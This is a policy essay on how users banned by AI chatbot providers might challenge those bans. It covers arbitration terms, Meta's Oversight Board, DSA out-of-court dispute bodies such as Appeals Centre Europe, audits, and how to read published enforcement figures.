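Consumers can sue Anthropic in an ordinary court and could try to bring a class action, but someone in Ohio may not want to sue in San Francisco over a $20 subscription. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* requires businesses to arbitrate and to allow 45 days for an informal settlement. European customers arbitrate in Dublin. Anthropic also excludes liability for any loss from a suspension, so the fintech company Belo would have struggled to recover the cost of its lost work if these terms applied to it.

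Google's *Terms of Service* contain the most useful promise to a suspected user. Where reasonably possible, Google will give notice and reasons before it acts, and a chance to clarify and fix the issue. Google can skip these steps if they would cause harm or compromise an investigation. A banned user could at least ask a court whether an exception applied.

SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) are the harshest of the four. The company can end access for no reason where the law permits. If its court clause fails and a dispute goes to the AAA, neither side may reveal that the arbitration exists unless the law requires disclosure, and the arbitrator can't grant an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it). These restrictions seem to conflict with the AAA's consumer protocol, which calls for arbitrators to be able to grant the same remedies as a court, so the AAA would have grounds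 to refuse the case.

### Could a banned user get the account back?

It seems possible for an arbitrator to order OpenAI to restore a ChatGPT account, since nothing in the company's terms prevents it. The terms allow only "individual relief", which includes giving one user access again. Arbitrators order similar remedies in other fields, such as when they tell an employer to reinstate a union member.

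 The arbitrator would first ask whether money is an adequate remedy, as California courts do before they order anyone to perform a contract.

It is for a casual user, but not for the pharmacology student. An order for the company to hand over her files could solve most of her problem. That order is also easier to win, because the company can comply without taking back a customer it distrusts.

Even a user who wins reinstatement might not keep the account for long. Anthropic can end a consumer's subscription for any reason, with a refund, and can end a business's contract with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's consumer terms list specific grounds for a ban, so its users have a stronger argument that a baseless ban breaks the contract.

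Anthropic's consumer terms make it easier for the company to get a court order against users who break its usage rules. Users agree in advance that an injunction is the best remedy and that Anthropic needn't prove any loss. The terms contain no equivalent provision for users whom Anthropic bans by mistake.

Delay may matter more than any of these rules. If a case against OpenAI took as long as Colvin's employment cases, the user would wait about 14 months, including the 60 days of informal talks. A dispute over one conversation should be much simpler than a dispute over a lost job, but even three months would be too long for the pharmacology student.

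### Keeping the arbitrator independent

The provider has to pay most of the cost of arbitration, because nobody will spend $1,000 to recover a $240 subscription. The danger is in letting it also decide who receives the money. A provider could instead pay a yearly sum, based on its number of users, into a fund that someone else controls. The arbitrators would then earn the same whoever won, and a large number of claims would not force the provider to settle bad ones. The fund would need a way to dismiss hopeless claims quickly, or scammers could use up its budget.

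Neither side should choose the arbitrator. If both sides could reject names from a list, the provider would have an advantage, because it would know how each person had ruled before and the novelist wouldn't. Random assignment from a fixed panel removes that advantage. Arbitrators should also serve for a set term, so that no company can have one removed for ruling against it, as happened to Bartholet. They and the body that employs them should disclose their main sources of income, and the body should also disclose its owners. These disclosures would have exposed the National Arbitration Forum's links much earlier.

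Publication lets outsiders check whether private arbitration works. Colvin could do his study only because California required arbitration bodies to publish the employer's name, the arbitrator's name and the result. The law doesn't require them to publish the arbitrator's reasons, so he couldn't tell whether the employees who lost had weak cases. UDRP panels publish their reasons, so readers can judge whether a particular decision makes sense.

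Reasons are especially important when there are few cases. A researcher would need about 460 awards from new arbitrators and as many from returning ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one Colvin found between them. If an AI provider had 20 awards a year, collecting that many would take more than 40 years.

Publishing decisions can harm the user. Someone wrongly accused of making child abuse material may prefer a private hearing to a public lawsuit, and might not bring a claim at all if it would attach their name to the accusation. An arbitration body can protect them by leaving their name and the private parts of the conversation out of the published decision. It should still name the company so that outsiders can see whether the same provider keeps making the same mistake.

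## Outside review and public reporting

Even if arbitrators published every award, outsiders would learn only about the few users who brought a claim. A provider can open its enforcement to outsiders in other ways. An independent body can review one user's ban and decide whether it was right. An auditor can test whether detection, notices and appeals work across all users. The provider can also publish figures that let anyone compare its enforcement with that of its rivals or with its own past record.

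A novelist who has lost his account needs an outside body to review his case, because an audit that found 98% of bans sound would not restore his account. But a body that reviews cases one at a time might restore 50 novelists' accounts without ever noticing that a classifier was flagging crime fiction.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, is the best-known outside reviewer of a technology company's decisions. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund it and added $150 million in 2022. The company can't take the money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it decides whether to give more. Meta chose the Board's first four co-chairs, then chose the other early members with them. The Board now leads the selection of new members, and the trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for an unwelcome decision.

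Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decision about a particular post or account unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the Board's wider recommendations, though it has to respond to them. In April 2025, the Board criticised Meta for changing its hate speech rules too hastily that January, but it couldn't reverse the change.

In its most famous case, the Board reviewed Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board agreed that Facebook had good reason to suspend him, but objected that the company's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proportionate penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. AI providers that impose bans with no end date could benefit from a similar review of whether their rules provide for the penalty and whether it is proportionate.

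The Board's main limitation is how few cases it decides. By the end of 2022, users had sent it more than two million appeals and it had published fewer than 50 decisions. By early 2026 it had published roughly 200. If those decisions used only half of Meta's $280 million, each cost about $700,000. A similar board could decide how AI providers should treat violent fiction, which would help thousands of writers, but almost none of them could get their own case heard.

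### Dispute bodies under the DSA

Article 21 of the DSA creates smaller reviewers that can handle far more cases. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a user can take a dispute over a removed post or closed account to any out-of-court dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body must be financially independent of platforms and users, and its members' pay can't depend on who wins. *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists such conditions for Irish applicants.

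Users pay the outside review body nothing or a nominal fee. If they win, the platform pays the body's fees and the users' reasonable expenses. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and users can still go to court. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but doesn't have to follow its decision.

Under Article 21, the user chooses which body hears the dispute, as the trademark owner does in domain name disputes, so a body might attract more cases by siding with users. Barata recognised this risk in *The Out-of-court Settlement Mechanism under the DSA*, but thought that the lack of binding power might instead lead bodies to favour platforms, because they have to make decisions that platforms are willing to accept.

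Appeals Centre Europe is one of these bodies. It covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but no AI chatbot. According to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026*, it received more than 24,000 disputes that year, of which about 12,400 fell within its remit and contained enough information. It issued 10,285 decisions, which took 65 days on average.

In 7,378 of those decisions, or 72%, the centre never saw the disputed material. It asks the platform for the material and waits 30 days. If nothing arrives, it can make a default decision in the user's favour without examining whether the user broke the rules. The platform can still leave the account closed. Users write to the centre every week to complain about this.

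Losing by default costs a platform very little. When the centre opened in 2024, it set the platforms' fee at €95 a case. At that price, a year of default decisions would cost about €700,000, split among several of the world's richest companies.

Suspended users fared worst. More than 14,000 people asked the centre to review a suspension. More than 5,000 of those requests were within its remit, but it could decide fewer than 150 of them on the evidence. The centre asks platforms for the last piece of content that led to the suspension, but they sometimes said they couldn't find it, or sent only the short biography from the user's profile. Some platforms argued that Article 21 doesn't cover suspensions for repeated violations. The centre rejects that argument.

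The centre also refuses cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Both rules would have made it hard for Athenia Rodney to bring a case. She lost her Facebook accounts over material that appeared after hackers seized them.

### Why 59% is not an error rate

Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 59% of the 2,907 cases in which it saw the material. Like the platforms' own overturn rates, this figure depends heavily on who complains. A platform that is right in 98% of its decisions could produce the same figure. Suppose it makes a million decisions, of which 20,000 are mistakes. If 1 in 20 people affected by a mistake complain to the centre, and 1 in 1,400 people affected by correct decisions do, the centre will receive 1,000 justified complaints and 700 unjustified ones, and will disagree with the platform in 59% of them.

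The 59% figure is also a poor measure of wrongful bans, because most of these cases, more than 2,100, concerned posts that someone wanted the platform to remove. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech brought over 1,000 of those, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. For posts that platforms had taken down, the centre disagreed with the platform in 52% of cases.

For suspensions, the figure was 35%. Suspensions are the closest comparison to a ChatGPT ban, but the evidence on them is the weakest because the platforms supplied the material in fewer than 3% of eligible cases. If the platforms were quicker to find files that supported their side, 35% is too low.

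Counting default decisions can greatly increase the share of decisions that go against platforms. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* repeats the centre's earlier announcement that more than three-quarters of its decisions had gone against the platforms, a figure that included defaults. With defaults included, the later year's figure would be 88%.

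### When the evidence is a private conversation

An AI provider that accepted outside review could easily end up with many default decisions too. Appeals Centre Europe can follow a link to a public post that a platform refuses to remove, but a private chat has no public link. The user may have a copy of the chat, but a scammer could delete the incriminating messages before sending it, so the reviewer also needs the provider's copy.

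The reviewer needs all the conversations the provider relied on, enough of the surrounding messages to understand them, and the reasons the provider recorded at the time. Asking for only the last message would work badly, because it might be a question about bus times from someone planning an attack, or the most violent line in a novelist's book.

The user can agree to share his own private information with the reviewer, but the chat may also contain other people's, such as a client's tax return that an accountant pasted in. The provider can black out names and figures that don't affect the decision, and let the reviewer read the rest through a secure system that doesn't allow downloads.

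When the provider bans someone, it also has to save the relevant conversations as evidence, and it should delete them once the time for outside review has passed. If it keeps no prompts for a business customer, as under OpenAI's zero data retention arrangement, it may have only a classifier's score. A reviewer should give that score little weight, because the customer can't check what produced it.

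Default decisions would be more useful if they had consequences. A provider that hasn't sent the evidence within ten days should normally have to restore the account. The exception is an accusation so grave that restoring the account could put lives at risk. For example, the user who asked about a pathogen and a railway station shouldn't get his account back because the provider missed the deadline. In such cases, a regulator should instead fine the provider and order it to produce the evidence.

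Most of this would need a new law or a voluntary commitment, because Article 21 probably doesn't reach bans over private chats.

### What an audit of ChatGPT could find

The DSA's yearly audits apply only to the largest services. An outside firm checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act and gives a "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" opinion on each set of duties. If any opinion is other than "positive", the company has a month to explain what it will change or why it won't.

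Auditors have access that dispute bodies lack. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, gives them access to all necessary data, including personal data, and lets them interview staff and use test systems. They can examine a sample instead of every case if they justify the sample's size. The regulation also mentions that they may have to test chat functions built on large language models.

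An audit could answer questions about ChatGPT that users can't. Auditors could count how many of 400 ban notices explain what the user did. They could check the logs to see how long staff spend on each appeal. They could also submit chapters from published crime novels through test accounts and see how many OpenAI's software flags.

Auditors might do none of this for private chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be covered only as a "related system" of ChatGPT's search engine. In that case, auditors could ask whether OpenAI had considered the risk of wrongful bans, but they might not check the bans themselves. If they leave something out because they could not audit it, their report must explain why.

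The auditors also start from the company's own benchmarks. If OpenAI set itself 60 days to answer an appeal and met that target, an auditor who found 60 days too slow could still conclude that OpenAI had complied. The Commission's rules provide for a "positive with comments" opinion in such cases.

OpenAI will choose and pay its auditor. The DSA forbids fees that depend on the result, and bars the auditor from selling related services to the company for a year before and after the audit. It also limits a firm to ten consecutive years with the same client, but a firm that wants to be rehired within that limit still has a reason to be lenient. KPMG (2026), an accountancy firm, compared earlier audits and found that results had steadily improved but that content moderation and transparency reporting remained difficult.

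OpenAI's first audit period begins around the new year, and the auditor then has up to a year to finish its report. The public may have to wait until 2028 to read it, and OpenAI may withhold parts it considers confidential. Claude will have no such audit for now. Anthropic calculated that it averaged "well below" the 45 million monthly EU users that would trigger one over the six months to October 2025.

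University researchers may get some answers sooner under Article 40, which lets those vetted by a regulator request data from the largest services on risks to society. A team could ask for a sample of bans to find out whether OpenAI's software flags Arabic speakers more often than others. OpenAI would have 15 days to object that the request endangers its security or trade secrets, and the regulator would decide. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* names Coimisiún na Meán as that regulator. The request could also fail because of the same doubt about private chats.

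### How published figures mislead

Published figures require the least effort of any outside check, but a reader can easily misunderstand them. OpenAI's DSA report for 2025, for example, counts warnings as suspensions. If the company sent 900 warnings and suspended 100 people, the table would show 1,000 suspensions. A rival that did the same but counted warnings separately would show 100, so OpenAI would look ten times as harsh.

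Waiting times have a similar problem. To get the median for a broad category, OpenAI takes the median of its subcategories' medians, regardless of how many cases each contains. Suppose it handles 10,000 reports of one kind in a median of 99 hours, and 10 of another kind in a median of one hour. The combined figure would be 50 hours, about half the wait in a typical case. OpenAI also reports any time from 1 to 30 minutes as "0 hours", so readers can't distinguish a careful half-hour review from a cursory one-minute review.

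OpenAI sorts the reports it receives by what the sender alleged, even when its staff found a different violation. A row labelled "fraud" may therefore include material that OpenAI removed for another reason or did not remove. OpenAI discloses this in its cover letter, but someone who opens only the spreadsheet could miss it.

Different reporting periods also make totals hard to compare. OpenAI's first DSA report covered 319 days of 2024, so its 2025 totals would be 14% higher even if its daily rate of actions had stayed the same. Anthropic's first report covered only the last eight months of 2025. If both companies had taken the same number of actions each day, OpenAI's 2025 total would be almost 50% higher than Anthropic's.

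Anthropic's worldwide totals avoid most of these problems because they give so little detail. Readers can't tell how many of the bans were reviewed by a person, or how long users waited for an answer to an appeal.

### A minimum table

A provider could fix much of this by publishing one page of figures. The table below uses invented numbers for a company that bans people on three grounds.

| Over six months | Fraud | Planned violence | Unsupported location |
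|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 60,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Suspensions | 20,000 | 700 | 5,000 |
| Bans | 200,000 | 400 | 90,000 |
| Bans decided without a human | 92% | 0% | 99% |
| Appeals against bans | 6,000 | 150 | 9,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 300 | 20 | 2,700 |
| Median time to decide an appeal | 9 days | 3 days | 24 days |
| Bans found wrong in a random sample | 1% | 8% | 15% |

If this company published only totals, it would report 290,400 bans and 3,020 reversals, and could say it had reversed just 1% of its bans. The full table shows a serious problem with location. About 13,500 of those bans were mistakes, more than four times as many as the company reversed. Software made nearly all of them, and people who appealed usually waited more than three weeks. The company could start by asking for proof of address before it bans anyone.

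The sampled error rate is the most important row because it includes people who never appealed. The company should publish it with a margin of error and briefly say who checked the sample. It should also report how many people the bans affected, since a single scammer may own 1,000 accounts and a ban on one business can shut out 70 employees.

Little of this would be new to the companies. The list of files in Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026) ("European Union DSA transparency report") shows that the standard EU template already has sections on appeals and automated tools. But Anthropic and OpenAI fill in this template only for the EU.

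The industry has also begun to propose its own metrics. Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI* recommends that AI companies count the accounts they act against for child sexual exploitation, and describes appeals data as relevant too. It also suggests reporting how many prompts led to a refusal or a closed conversation, and separating out material from the company's own safety testing. Both ideas would work for other kinds of misuse. If test material were not separated out, a company that tested its model more thoroughly would appear to have more misuse.

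A scammer who knows that 92% of fraud bans are automatic learns almost nothing about how to avoid one, although companies may object that such figures help criminals. An estimate of missed violations is more sensitive, because it could show which crimes the software rarely catches. A provider could give that estimate to a regulator and publish a rougher version. It should also merge very small categories, since reporting a single ban for planned violence in Malta might identify someone.

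### Who should review bans by AI providers

The table compares four possible reviewers of individual bans. An ombudsman here is a complaints officer who works for the provider but outside the team that bans people.

| Reviewer | Independence | Access to evidence | Speed | Cost | Safety of sensitive details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal ombudsman | Weak | Full | Days | Low | Good, since nothing leaves the company |
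| Shared industry board | Moderate | Good, if members must cooperate | Weeks or months | High for long written decisions | Good, with one secure system |
| Certified bodies | Good | Poor so far | About two months | Moderate | Mixed, since several bodies hold files |
| Regulator | Strong against companies, weaker against governments | Strong, since it can compel | Probably months | High, and partly public | Good security, but the state reads the chats |

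Only an ombudsman is likely to help the pharmacology student nine days before her deadline. The DSA offers a model for protecting the ombudsman. It requires the largest services to have a head of compliance who works independently of the business, reports directly to top management and can't be removed without management's approval. But management might still cut the budget of an ombudsman who restored too many accounts. The ombudsman would be safer with a fixed term and the right to publish an annual report without the company's permission.

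Several providers could share a review board and split its cost by number of users. The board could employ specialists, such as a biologist and a hacking expert, whom a small provider couldn't keep busy. It would also see when two companies made the same mistake. But the providers might all prefer a cheap and lenient board, just as the National Arbitration Forum's ownership suited debt collectors. The providers shouldn't choose who sits on the board, and they shouldn't see one another's files, because the files would reveal detection methods to competitors.

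Certified bodies seem the best choice for most ordinary bans, provided that the law gives them access to the evidence. They are independent of the provider, and Appeals Centre Europe has shown that one such body can decide 10,000 cases a year. But AI bans could easily overwhelm it. Anthropic's users lost, or were still awaiting decisions on, about 356,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. If 5% of those appeals went to outside review, that would be 17,800 cases in six months, more than three times as many as the centre now decides in that time. Anthropic could afford the cost, about €1.7 million at €95 per case, but finding enough trained people would be harder.

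Outside review bodies should be able to order small remedies quickly. For example, a reviewer could decide within two days that a student should get a copy of her notes, usually without needing to read the flagged conversation first.

A regulator is better suited to checking the whole system than to hearing individual appeals. It can demand documents that a company would rather keep private, and it can compare providers. It is also the best reviewer for a few kinds of evidence that shouldn't circulate. An ordinary dispute body shouldn't hold working instructions for making a pathogen, and in many countries it would commit a crime by storing child abuse images.

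The argument against giving a regulator more cases is that regulators are part of the state. Someone banned for asking how to organise a protest may not want officials to read the chat, and a government that can review bans could use that power to press for more of them. Users should therefore be able to choose a private body to review the ban, unless the evidence is too dangerous to share. When a regulator does take a case, its staff should not pass the conversation to the police unless it reveals a threat that the provider should have reported.
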